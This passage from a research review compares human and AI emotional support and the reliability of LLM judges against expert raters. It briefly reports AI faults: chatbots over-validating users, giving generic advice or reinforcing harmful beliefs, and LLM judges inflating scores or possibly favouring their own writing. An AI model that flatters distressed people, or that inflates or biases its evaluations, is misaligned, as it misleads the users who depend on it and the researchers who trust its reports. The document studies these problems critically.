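Differences in training may matter more in a conversation, where timing counts. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) studied 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore, most of them volunteers without a professional licence. Each chatted for about half an hour with a distressed client played by GPT-4o, while the same model suggested replies. Nine used some of the suggestions, usually after editing them. Six mental health professionals, mostly counsellors, then reviewed recordings of two chats each.

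The professionals praised much of the paraphrasing and encouragement, but also found faults the peer supporters had apparently not noticed. The peer supporters generally thought they had avoided giving advice, but the professionals saw advice that came too early in both short and long chats. One peer supporter described trying to make the client feel that they were "in it together", while the professional who reviewed that chat thought it resembled coaching. In another chat, the client mentioned wanting to escape from everything, and the peer supporter moved towards solutions without checking whether this was a sign of danger.

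These criticisms come from interviews, and Sim and colleagues give no figure for agreement on the quality of the replies. Their agreement figures cover only how convincing the simulated client was. In 5 of the 12 chats, peer supporters and professionals gave the same yes-or-no answer on whether the client seemed natural. Chance alone would produce about 6.3 matches, so kappa is −0.24. The two groups' ratings of how human and how realistic the client seemed were also only weakly correlated (0.20 and 0.18).

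Training may not be the only reason for these differences, because the peer supporters were judging conversations they had just taken part in, while the professionals were watching recordings. Only one professional reviewed each chat, so another might have liked it better. Sim and colleagues don't treat the professionals' judgments as the correct standard. Talking about one's own experience can look like a lapse in professional counselling and still be a normal part of peer support.

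### LLM judges compared with experts and crowdworkers

Kumar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three kinds of rater. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and compared how crowdworkers, LLMs and three communication experts rated them on 21 questions about empathic communication. Most of the LLM results are from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly.

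The LLM's median weighted kappa with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.58). The crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33. The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table supports 0.33. The LLM tended to do well on the same questions as the experts, and was best at judging whether the supporter had encouraged the seeker to say more (0.86).

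Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They sometimes interpreted a reply in the opposite way from the experts. One supporter said that "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the seeker's trouble as everybody's. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought the reply validated the seeker's emotions or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker made this kind of reversal, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

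On the same question, whether a supporter had dismissed the seeker's emotions, the LLM's agreement with the experts (kappa) was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts. Kappa can be unstable when a behaviour is rare, so this figure is less certain than the others. Still, dismissing someone's feelings is one of the worst things a supporter can do, and a judge with a good median score could miss it.

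The comparison also favoured the LLM somewhat. Its prompt included the researchers' account of empathic communication and, for each dataset, three examples scored by the experts, who co-authored the paper. The LLM may therefore have learned the experts' particular scoring conventions, which most crowdworkers had no chance to learn.

The experts may also not have been the right standard for every question. For six questions in one dataset, the seekers had reported how the reply made them feel, and the crowdworkers' ratings agreed better with these reports than the experts' did (0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that seekers and crowdworkers may have agreed because politeness inflated both groups' ratings. Even so, agreement with experts isn't enough to validate a judge if a researcher wants to know whether the seeker felt understood.

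Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, recommends LLMs as judges but is more critical of them as companions. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, he describes their "over-validation", such as telling someone they did everything right instead of telling them a hard truth. An LLM judge that can identify empathetic language may still miss when a reply contains too much of it.

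### When an LLM judge can replace trained raters

An LLM judge is most credible when the question concerns something visible in the text and trained raters already agree on the answer, such as whether the reply gives advice. It is less credible on whether the reply is good support, because that isn't visible in the text and trained raters don't already agree on it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes an earlier study of mental health replies in which LLM judges hardly agreed with people, and suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may explain this.

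Recent models still have trouble with broad questions, such as how good a counselling session is overall. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025, updated August 2026), Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues compared four LLM judges with 15 counselling experts on 18 simulated Japanese counselling sessions. All four judges overrated the sessions' overall quality, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale.

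Overrating skewed the comparison because it raised some scores more than others. GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor in 12 of the sessions, six with only a minimal instruction and six with a structured prompt that told it to reflect the client's words twice before each question. The table gives average scores for both sets.

| Rater | Overall, minimal | Overall, structured | Empathy, minimal | Empathy, structured |
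|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.19 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 2.75 | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.72 | 3.56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 2.64 | 3.89 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored the minimal ones higher on overall quality, and Opus 4.8 scored the two about the same. On empathy, all four judges ranked the sessions in the same order as the experts did. The sample is only twelve sessions from an old model, but the results fit the view that LLM judges do better with narrow questions.

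The LLM judges' explanations suggest that they scored generously because they often rewarded a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick progress to a plan, while the experts complained of shallow reflection and too much direction. Running the same judge again doesn't reveal this kind of error. Kiuchi and colleagues scored every session three times, and some judges gave almost identical scores each time but remained far from the experts. Agreement between individual experts was low (0.20 to 0.26 on most measures), but by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of nine experts' scores has a reliability of roughly 0.7, so gaps of more than a point are hard to dismiss. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) also found that LLM judges gave inflated scores in a larger set of 1,000 conversations, although those scores broadly followed the human ratings.

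Using several LLM judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *What Users Cannot See*, Qwen and Claude agreed with each other on endorsement (0.75) more than either agreed with the trained raters (0.63 and 0.65). The difference could come from noise in the trained raters' scores or from errors that the two models share. Chi and colleagues warn that LLM judges may have the same blind spots as the model whose replies they score, even when the judge and the model come from different companies.

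A model might also favour its own writing, as GPT-4o may have done in Bergner and colleagues' study. Chi and colleagues found less cause for concern when they had GPT-5.3 score its own replies and compared its scores with Qwen's. The two models agreed well on endorsement overall (0.78), and Qwen's scores were slightly higher on average. They agreed much less (0.36) on whether replies in the therapist role had treated the seeker's interpretation as fact, perhaps because those replies do it more subtly.

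When an LLM judge compares human and model replies, its errors on each kind of reply matter more than its average agreement with experts. Kumar and colleagues used only human-written replies, so their result doesn't show how well an LLM judges text by another LLM. If experts give both kinds of reply the same average score, but an LLM judge overrates the human replies by 0.3 points and the model replies by 0.8, the model replies will score half a point higher with the judge. To detect this bias, researchers need trained raters to score a sample of both kinds of reply without knowing which is which.

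## Judging one reply and judging a conversation

Most comparisons of people and models show raters a single reply, so even an unbiased rater can judge only that reply, and nobody finds out how the seeker would have responded. Bai and colleagues listed this as a weakness of their study, but nearly all the comparisons described so far share it.

### Four designs

Comparisons differ in how much of a conversation the rater sees and in whether a seeker ever answers the supporter.

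| Design | What the rater judges | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post, one reply | a reply to a single message | Gueorguieva and colleagues' replies to Reddit posts | any earlier exchange, and the seeker's answer |
| Dialogue history, one next reply | the next message in a conversation that others began | Bai and colleagues' replies to ESConv histories | the seeker's answer, and the effects of the writer's own earlier messages |
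| Finished conversation, outside rater | a whole transcript or recording | Kiuchi and colleagues' simulated counselling sessions | whatever the seeker felt but did not write |
| Live conversation, rated by its participant | a conversation the rater has just had | *SENSE-7* | an outsider's view, and a second supporter answering the same messages |

Judging one reply to one post takes little effort, and it suits some real situations, since someone who posts on a forum may get only one answer from each stranger. In therapy, this method misses more of what matters. For *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, clinicians rated replies to invented patient messages in online cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Average ratings of the model's and the therapists' replies differed by 0.22 points or less on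 five-point scales. In their comments, however, the clinicians said the model's empathy was sometimes excessive and came at the expense of challenging the patient. How much that matters depends on what the patient does next, which the study could not show because the invented patients never responded to the replies.

A dialogue history lets raters see whether a reply picks up something the seeker mentioned earlier or repeats a suggestion the seeker has already turned down. But the researcher has to keep the history fixed so that every writer answers the same message. A model that would have given hasty advice at the start therefore never has to deal with the seeker's irritated answer to it.

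Someone who reads a finished conversation can see whether the supporter recovered from a mistake. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), psychologists used this design to compare LLMs directly with human peers in CBT. Researchers who need many transcripts quickly often simulate the seeker. For *ESC-Eval* (2024), Zhao, Li and colleagues collected 2,801 role descriptions from seven datasets and trained a model to play the roles. In *ESC-Judge* (2025), Madani and Srihari also automated the judging, using Clara Hill's counselling model as their standard. Simulated seekers never drop out, but they have no distress to relieve, so a report of feeling better is a model's prediction of how a person would react.

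Only a participant in a live conversation knows whether the advice fitted and whether the questions were welcome, but they may miss things an outsider would notice, such as a reply that endorses a one-sided account. Researchers also can't compare replies to the same message, because no two live conversations are alike. They have to assign people to supporters at random and recruit enough people for individual differences to average out.

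### Failures that appear only over several messages

Raters can easily miss premature advice when they judge a single reply. A third-party rater knows no more than the supporter about what the seeker has left out, so a suggestion that doesn't address the real problem can look specific and feasible to both.

In one of several examples from *SENSE-7*, whose participants rated their own conversations with AI models, a participant wrote about the effect of a difficult boss and rated the model's reply "Very poor" because it was "jumping to solutions right away". When the participant said more about their feelings, the model kept pushing the same solution. Someone who read only the first reply might have noticed that it rushed to a solution, but couldn't have seen that the model kept pushing it.

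Another participant was worried about making progress on several projects. The model sent seven suggestions, which the participant called "kind of overwhelming". Its next reply apologised and offered three simpler ones. The participant rated that reply "Poor" and called the empathy superficial. Taken alone, the reply is decent, since it admits the mistake and shortens the list, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that the participant might not want another list at all.

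Raters may undervalue questions. "What did he say when you told him?" contains no comfort or advice, and its value depends on the answer. If the seeker replies that they haven't told him, the supporter has learned what the conversation should be about. In a comparison of single replies, the seeker never answers, so raters judge the question against replies that already contain reassurance and a plan.

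Repeated reassurance, like automatic validation, is hard to spot in a single reply. If a supporter writes "you're doing the best you can" in four replies and a different rater judges each one, all four raters may find the reply kind, even though the seeker receives the same reassurance four times.

### An invented example in four turns

Suppose a woman writes that her father moved into a care home on Monday and that she keeps crying at work. She doesn't mention that she once promised him he would never have to leave his house. Two supporters answer her in separate conversations, one with fuller replies and one with briefer ones. To imitate a rater who favors comprehensive replies, we can give each reply one point for each kind of support it contains: acknowledging a feeling, reassuring, asking a question and making a suggestion.

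| Turn | What the fuller supporter does | Points | What the briefer supporter does | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | says how painful this must be, calls her a caring daughter, suggests regular visits | 3 | says it sounds like an awful week, asks what has been hardest | 2 |
| 2 | says it makes sense that visits are draining, asks how long they last, suggests shorter ones | 3 | says that must have hurt, asks what she told him | 2 |
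| 3 | acknowledges her frustration, says she is doing her best, suggests a carers' group | 3 | says the promise must weigh on her | 1 |
| 4 | says how hard this is, tells her she is stronger than she thinks, suggests a restful weekend | 3 | says the guilt makes sense, suggests a first sentence for telling him the truth | 2 |

In the fuller supporter's conversation, the woman answers the first reply by saying the visits are the problem. The supporter thinks she means they tire her. She writes that this isn't what she meant, and the supporter offers sympathy and another suggestion. She answers "ok, thanks", and neither of them ever mentions the promise.

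In the conversation with the briefer supporter, she answers the first question by saying that her father wants to know when he is coming home. She answers the second by saying that she told him "soon", and that she had promised him this would never happen. After the third reply, she writes that she wants to stop lying to him but doesn't know how to begin.

The fuller supporter scores higher on every turn and wins 12 points to 7 overall. But only the briefer supporter has found out what was wrong, and their single suggestion addresses it. If the woman had rated her distress before and after each conversation, as ESConv's seekers did, it would probably have fallen further in the briefer one.

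Counting kinds of support is crude, and a thoughtful rater might well prefer the briefer reply in the first turn. After that turn, the two supporters are answering different messages, so nobody can compare them on equal terms. If a researcher gave both of them the fuller supporter's conversation history, the briefer supporter would have to repair a misunderstanding they hadn't caused. The questions could also easily fail in a different example. A woman who had already decided to tell her father the truth, and wanted help with the wording, might have given up after the second question.

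### HEART: people and models in the middle of a conversation

Iyer and colleagues built the HEART benchmark from 300 multi-turn dialogue histories, 280 of them ordinary ESConv conversations and 20 with a hostile seeker. Each history had three replies written by people from a group of twelve, which included crowdworkers and clinicians, and one reply from each model. In blind pairwise comparisons, human raters chose the reply that continued the conversation better.

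When raters compared a person's reply with a model's, they chose the model's in 46.8% of comparisons, the person's in 35.8% and neither in 17.4%. Excluding ties, the models won 57%, a gap of just under 50 Elo points. This modest lead is an average across models as different as GPT-5 and the older Llama models at the bottom of the ranking. It is unclear how the ties arose, because Iyer and colleagues write elsewhere that judges had to pick a winner.

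LLM judges chose the same reply as the human raters in 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (79.5%). If chance agreement is 50%, 78.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57. Agreement dropped to 61.3% when the human raters were divided and the LLM judges' scores were mixed. When the LLM judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm replies that would have suited almost any seeker. They also agreed more with each other (85.9%) than with people, as Qwen and Claude did when judging endorsement in *What Users Cannot See*.

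The HEART paper gives conflicting accounts of whether people or LLM judges produced its Elo ratings, so it is impossible to establish which did. In one passage, Iyer and colleagues describe fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices by annotators who had not seen the scoring rubric. In a caption about the evaluation procedure, the judges are also human, but they use the rubric and number eight rather than 15. In another caption, the Elo scores come from LLM judges, and the discussion of the ranking also treats it as model-based evaluation.

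It is unclear from the ratings alone whether they came from LLM judges or from people. Their order nearly matches that of the win rates, which came from LLM judges, but human choices might have produced a similar order. GPT-5's 102-point lead over the best human replies may therefore reflect LLM judges' preferences, while the 46.8% figure certainly comes from people.

The ranking also matters commercially to Hippocratic AI, which employs two of the paper's authors, including the corresponding author. Its model, Polaris 4.0, came within eight points of GPT-5, and the paper includes a section arguing that Polaris is unusually well suited to real-time voice conversations in healthcare. Blind judging protects against raters favouring a company by name, but not against choices of task or rubric that happen to suit one model. Iyer and colleagues advise against using HEART scores in marketing without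 clearly documenting the evaluation conditions and the human baseline.

The 20 hostile histories are the closest test of how supporters handle pushback. Iyer and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the seeker's messages so that the seeker was angry from the start, grew angrier gradually or lost their temper partway through. Leading models that had outscored people on ordinary histories only matched them on the hostile ones. People more often named the tension and also set boundaries, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere.

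Twenty histories are too few to establish parity, and Iyer and colleagues call this part exploratory. The rewriting also left the earlier supporter's messages unchanged, so the supporter may seem oddly unmoved by the seeker's anger. Any reply that then acknowledges the anger could look good by comparison.

Models also drew on a narrower range of strategies, which fits the template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. Iyer and colleagues sorted the replies into 15 strategies, such as validating emotions, clarifying and offering a different perspective. The gap between the most and least used strategy was 60 percentage points in the human replies and 71 to 80 in those of the four main model families. Some of this difference may come from pooling the replies of twelve people, which will look varied together even if each person relies on a few favourite strategies. A seeker talks to one supporter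 at a time, so it would be fairer to compare one person's replies across many histories with one model's.

HEART includes dialogue histories but tests only the next reply. When a writer acknowledged the tension with an angry seeker, for example, the test could not show whether the seeker calmed down.

### When a very short reply is the right one

A supporter who writes only "mm-hm" would do badly in any of these comparisons, although counsellors learn to use such minimal responses deliberately to show attention without interrupting. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) counted both brief acknowledgements, such as "I see", and brief reflections, such as "that sounds difficult".

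Minimal responses made up 4.0% of counsellors' turns in a dataset of Chinese text counselling and 4.8% in a Japanese one. In English transcripts, mostly from face-to-face counselling, the share was 20.7%. Four datasets of counselling written by LLMs contained only 74 minimal responses in 911,276 turns, or about one in 12,000. Many turns in these datasets end with a question instead, including 67% of turns in one dataset. Qi cites a review that links frequent questioning with lower perceived empathy and helpfulness, so these questions aren't an adequate substitute for listening.

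Qi then selected moments at which a human counsellor had given a minimal response and had models write the next reply. Without instructions to do so, GPT-5.4 gave no minimal responses in 284 Chinese and 300 Japanese contexts. When instructed to prioritise them while the client was still talking about their feelings or experiences, it gave one in 97% of the Chinese contexts and 82% of the Japanese ones.

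Two smaller LLMs judged the replies, both for general quality and for the risk of interrupting the client. These are the results for the Chinese contexts:

| Writer | Average length (characters) | Quality (0–2.25) | Interruption risk (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human counsellors | 5.3 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 132.1 | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.4, told to prioritise minimal responses | 8.5 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

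The quality score averages four ratings: comprehensiveness (up to 2 points), professionalism (3), authenticity (3) and safety (1). The highest possible average is (2 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, so GPT-5.4's long replies came within 0.02 of a perfect score. The counsellors scored (0.10 + 0.16 + 0.59 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.46, more than half of it from the safety rating. The same judges also considered these GPT-5.4 replies likely to interrupt the client.

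This study includes human replies, but the comparison isn't neutral. Qi chose the contexts because the counsellor had replied briefly in them, so the test can't show how often a supporter should be brief. When scoring interruption, the judges also saw the client's next message, in which the client carried on talking after a short acknowledgement. This makes a long reply in the same place look intrusive. No clients or counsellors served as raters. Qi also warns that a supporter who keeps saying "Hmm" may come across as mechanical or irritating.

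Despite these objections, the quality score can't be used to test whether models are brief at the right moments. It gives a trained counsellor's acknowledgement 0.46 out of 2.25, even at moments selected to suit an acknowledgement.

### People who rate their own conversations

The 109 participants in *SENSE-7* worked for a large technology company. Over about four weeks, they had 695 conversations with AI agents based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, averaging ten turns each. After each conversation, they went back and rated the agent's replies for empathy. Knowing how the conversation had ended may have influenced their ratings of the early replies.

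Reply length had no significant effect on the empathy ratings of single replies or whole conversations. This is compatible with Sotolar and colleagues' result for very short replies, because the replies here were longer. They averaged 1,369 characters, probably more than 200 words, and even the agent with the shortest replies averaged 651 characters. Participants also considered empathy irrelevant to more than half of the turns, and only 30% of the conversations were about personal issues, so the result is weaker evidence about emotional support than the number of conversations suggests.

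Conversations in which the participant rated at least one reply poor or very poor scored 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the model, the topic and the participant's characteristics. The published averages imply that about a quarter of conversations contained such a reply. Averaging ratings of isolated replies would largely hide the effect of a bad reply. If nine replies score 4.5 and one scores 1.5, the average is still 4.2, but the participant may remember the bad reply.

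Someone already annoyed with the agent may rate both the reply and the conversation harshly, which could explain part of the effect. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, at 11.7 turns compared with 9.5. Participants may have needed extra turns to correct the agent, or longer conversations may give an agent more chances to make mistakes. The study had no human supporters, so it can't show whether people make fewer such mistakes or recover from them better.

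In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) followed 19 adults aged 18 to 33 who used PAIR, a companion based on Claude Opus 4.8, for two weeks and completed 1,093 sessions. Participants rated how pleasant they felt on a nine-point scale before and after each guided conversation. The average rating rose by 0.53 points. It rose by 1.88 in sessions that began in an anxious state and fell by 0.11 in sessions that began with a rating of 7 or above.

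Some of that pattern would appear without any support. People who report a very bad moment are often near their lowest point, so their next rating tends to be higher whatever they do in between. Very good moments also tend to fade. The study had neither a human supporter nor a control group. Quan and colleagues suggest comparing PAIR with unguided journaling, which would show how much of the improvement comes from writing the problem down.

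The interviews are more informative about what happens over several conversations. Fourteen participants said that clarifying questions had helped the companion reach an accurate interpretation, and one thought it understood a situation well after three or four exchanges. Whether participants felt understood was almost unrelated to how accurately the companion estimated their emotions. The correlations with the size of the error were all about 0.1 or less, though participants rarely gave low ratings for understanding, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

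Participants in the same interviews described failures that no single reply would reveal. Twelve of the 19 said the companion had forgotten something they had told it. Nine said their corrections did not last or that they had eventually stopped correcting it. One received suggestions she had already tried without success, and a rater who saw only those suggestions would have had no reason to mark them down. Another found solutions overwhelming when "you just want something to listen to you".

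Yet ratings of helpfulness rose slightly, from an average of 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. This is some evidence against the idea that people quickly tire of formulaic support, but five of the original 24 participants had withdrawn, and the study didn't vary how repetitive the replies were. Nine participants also learned to work around the companion by changing how they wrote to it, and one couldn't tell whether it had improved or she had become better at using it. Another began to share less after receiving repetitive advice.

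### Scoring whole therapy sessions

Psychologists already have scales for judging how well a therapist conducts a session, and some researchers now apply them to chatbots. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of cognitive behavioral therapy with a chatbot. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that each session lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts with the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which has a maximum of 66 points and a usual competence threshold of 40. The chatbot reached the threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions.

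According to Dolan, the chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, such as communicating empathy and validating feelings. It did worse on techniques specific to CBT, including identifying the client's key beliefs, guiding the client to their own discoveries and adapting the treatment to the person. This fits the pattern in comparisons of single replies. A supporter can express empathy in one message, but usually needs several exchanges to find out what someone believes and why.

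The comparison with humans is indirect, because Herbener and colleagues took their figures for therapists from 18 earlier studies that had used the same scale. Overall, the chatbot scored significantly lower than the therapists (d = −0.30), with an adjusted average of 38.1 points against 40.3. It did not differ significantly from the therapists in the six studies of high methodological quality (d = −0.08), and it scored higher than those in five medium-quality studies (d = 0.52). Its lower overall score must therefore come mainly from the comparison with the remaining studies. As with single replies, the result depends heavily on which humans the researcher chooses.

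The conditions differed too. The graduate students knew they were scoring an AI and had only text to judge, although the scale's designers intended it for audio or video recordings. Arthur Herbener, the lead author, told Dolan that similar competence scores don't mean chatbots and therapists are equally effective.

Other researchers have examined whole sessions for particular faults. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* applies a scale for behavioural activation, a treatment that encourages people to take up rewarding activities again. The scale can show which parts of the treatment a chatbot delivered properly, but the clients were artificial, so the evaluation could not show whether the treatment made people feel better. In a study described by Asianet Newsable, seven trained peer counsellors played the client, and three licensed psychologists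 reviewed selected transcripts. They found chatbots that gave generic advice without regard to the person's circumstances, pushed the conversation too forcefully or reinforced harmful beliefs.

AI and human support can be compared directly in live conversation. Huang, Wu and Yang describe a four-week randomised trial in which young adults with anxiety received online CBT from an AI, online CBT from a person they believed to be an AI, or no treatment. The outcomes included anxiety and sleep quality. Because both treatment groups believed they were talking to an AI, that belief could not explain a difference between them.

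## Readers, recipients and the effect of knowing the author

Outside an experiment, people usually know whether they are writing to a friend or a chatbot, and this can change how they respond to the same words. Most of the comparisons described so far hid the author from the raters, and most used raters who weren't in distress themselves.

### What only the recipient knows

Suppose someone writes, "My dog died yesterday. I keep thinking I should have taken him to the vet sooner," and a supporter replies, "You loved him and did everything you could." A third-party rater will probably think the reply is kind. But the recipient knows that they put off the vet for two weeks to save money. The reply may relieve them or convince them that the supporter wasn't listening, and the rater can't tell which.

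The recipient also needs comfort, while a rater who isn't upset can only judge whether a reply looks comforting. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, which used third-party readers, lists this among its limitations and suggests that people in acute need of empathy may be more reluctant to accept it from a machine.

Recipients are harder to study, though, because each reply has only one. If that recipient rates every reply a 7, nobody else's score can correct for it.

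### Replies to people's own problems

Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) was an influential early test with recipients. cjleelab's Korean course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, describes the procedure and reruns the analysis on the study's public data. In the first stage, 501 people described a complex situation they were dealing with. Either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, then wrote a reply. The researchers matched the length of Bing's replies to the median length of the human ones, which rules out length, the most obvious rival explanation for any difference in how recipients responded.

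In the last stage, 456 of the recipients read the reply to their own situation. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that Bing had, whether or not this was true. The recipients then rated six statements about feeling heard, such as "This response makes me feel understood".

A two-by-two design varies the actual author and the stated author independently. This separates the effect of the text from the label effect, which is the change in a rating caused by telling people that a human or an AI wrote the reply. Yin and colleagues found that Bing's text made recipients feel more heard, but that the AI label made them feel less heard.

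The course page doesn't give these effects in points, but its figures allow an estimate. An analysis of variance attributes a "sum of squares" to each factor, meaning the amount of variation in the ratings that goes with it. If the four groups are about equal in size, the gap between the two averages is:

gap = 2 × √(sum of squares / number of people)

With 455 people in the data, the sum of squares for the actual author (40.5) corresponds to a gap of 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, and the sum of squares for the stated author (55.8) corresponds to a gap of 0.7. The table applies these gaps to an arbitrary starting score of 5.0.

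| Actual author | Stated author: human | Stated author: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| AI | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Reading down either column shows the effect of the text, a gain of 0.6 for the AI. Reading across either row shows the effect of the label, a loss of 0.7. The loss is the same in both rows because the study found no sign that the label mattered more for one kind of text than the other.

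Replies with truthful labels (top left and bottom right cells) score almost the same, at 5.0 and 4.9. Ovsyannikova and colleagues likewise report that people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. The same data therefore support three headlines: the AI wrote better replies, people prefer replies they believe are human, and it makes no difference whether you turn to an AI or a human.

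By the same calculation, the AI label lowered ratings by only about 0.3 points when recipients rated how accurately the reply had captured what they said, but by about 1.0 when they rated their connection to the responder. The AI's text had an advantage of about 0.7 on both, so with truthful labels the AI would come out ahead on accuracy and behind on connection. This makes sense because connection requires someone to connect with, whereas recipients can check a summary against their own story whoever wrote it.

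Bing's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, by about 0.44 standard deviations, which is close to the pooled 0.54 in the meta-analysis by Gueorguieva and colleagues. The models' lead therefore doesn't seem to come from asking outsiders rather than recipients. But the human writers in Yin and colleagues' study were online participants replying to strangers, so it has the same weak baseline as many other studies.

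### The same AI text under two labels

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the author label in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described their own emotional situations and received a reply that an AI had always written. Only the stated author varied, as in the bottom row of the table above. The studies therefore measure the label's effect separately from any difference in the text, but they can't show how well people write.

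Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. They also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The effect held across different reply lengths, waiting times and models, and came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the recipient and sharing their feelings.

In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of the nine studies with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhao reports that the original researchers told participants they were paired with either an AI or another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote a reply. The human label raised perceived empathy by d = 0.34 in the original study and d = 0.47 in the replication, where ratings averaged 9.15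 out of 10 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label. On average, even participants who thought an AI had answered them found the reply very empathic.

A human label helps a reply only if the recipient believes it. Rubin and colleagues found that the more participants suspected a supposedly human reply had been written with AI help, the less empathy they saw in it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports a similar result for advice openly described as the work of a human and an AI together. Readers rated it no more empathic than advice labelled as AI alone, and both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled as human. Zhao's replication found no clear effect of suspicion, but it had far fewer participants than the original. If suspicion matters, human supporters may lose some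 of their advantage as more people use AI to write personal messages.

### A study that found little label effect

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, from February 2026, challenged these results. Its participants read relationship advice addressed to someone else, a friend facing a possible breakup. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half. Each participant read five texts, all with the same authorship label. The study found limited evidence of a bias against AI-labelled text.

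The second of its two experiments, with 500 participants, filled all four cells. The scores are out of 5.

| Rating | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the advice | 3.67 | 3.28 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Author detects the person's emotions | 3.65 | 3.37 | 4.22 | 4.13 |
| Author seems to share the emotions | 3.44 | 3.12 | 3.39 | 3.05 |
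| Author is motivated to engage with empathy | 4.04 | 3.83 | 4.37 | 4.19 |

With truthful labels, GPT-4's advice still scored higher than the human advice on three of the four ratings. The human advice scored 0.39 points higher on the fourth, which was whether the author seemed to share the person's emotions. That lead came entirely from the label, because the two kinds of text scored almost the same when they had the same label.

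The label lowers the score in every row, whoever wrote the text, and it did so in the first experiment too, for a total of 16 comparisons. In the second experiment, the label effect was significant for satisfaction and shared emotion at the study's threshold of p < 0.01. The effects on motivation (p = 0.012) and detecting emotions (p = 0.04) were not, but all four would have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The study's conclusion that the bias is limited therefore depends partly on its strict threshold.

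To compare this with Rubin and colleagues' results, we can take only the AI-written texts and divide the difference in ratings between the labels by the standard deviation. The label effect is then about 0.19 for satisfaction, 0.11 for detecting emotions, 0.31 for sharing them and 0.23 for motivation. The effect on sharing emotions is close to the 0.34 in Rubin and colleagues' first study, although that figure was for empathy in general. The two studies disagree less about the size of the effect than their abstracts suggest. Both also fit the pattern in Yin and colleagues' data, in which knowing the author has more effect on people's sense that somebody cares than on their view of whether the problem was understood. Zhao's replication also found a clear label effect on shared feeling and care but not on understanding.

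Still, the effect does seem smaller among the readers of relationship advice, and there are several plausible reasons:

- The readers had no problem of their own. Believing that a stranger has spent a minute thinking about you may be comforting in itself, but there is no such comfort in reading a stranger's advice to somebody else.
- Many readers didn't take in the label. In the first experiment, 288 of 931 people couldn't recall their instructions at the end, and the researchers excluded them. In the second, the label appeared on every page with a matching icon. Only 103 of 616 then failed the check, and more of the label effects were significant.
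- The AI texts were unusually human. GPT-4 had instructions to sound like a person, and the researchers picked the 50 results that earlier readers had found most human. If an AI label does more damage when stock phrases seem to confirm it, this selection would hide part of the damage.
- The study used one question for each kind of empathy, while Rubin and colleagues used several. Single questions give noisier answers, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

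The study also suggests that people may have grown used to friendly AI text. That may be right, but Zhao still found a substantial label effect in December 2025, so the first two reasons seem more convincing.

Telling raters who wrote a text can reverse their ranking. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes a study of therapy transcripts in which the AI-written text had scored higher for empathy. Once the researchers revealed the true authors, people rated the human transcripts higher for empathy, factual correctness and professionalism. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, showing the author reduced GPT-4's lead without reversing it.

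An AI label can also help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) report six studies with 3,341 participants, in which people were less afraid of being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a person, and this lower fear improved their well-being. Someone ashamed of a relapse or a debt might open up more readily to a chatbot because there is no person on the other end, even though that same absence makes its sympathy seem hollow to others. Ratings of empathy wouldn't capture this benefit.

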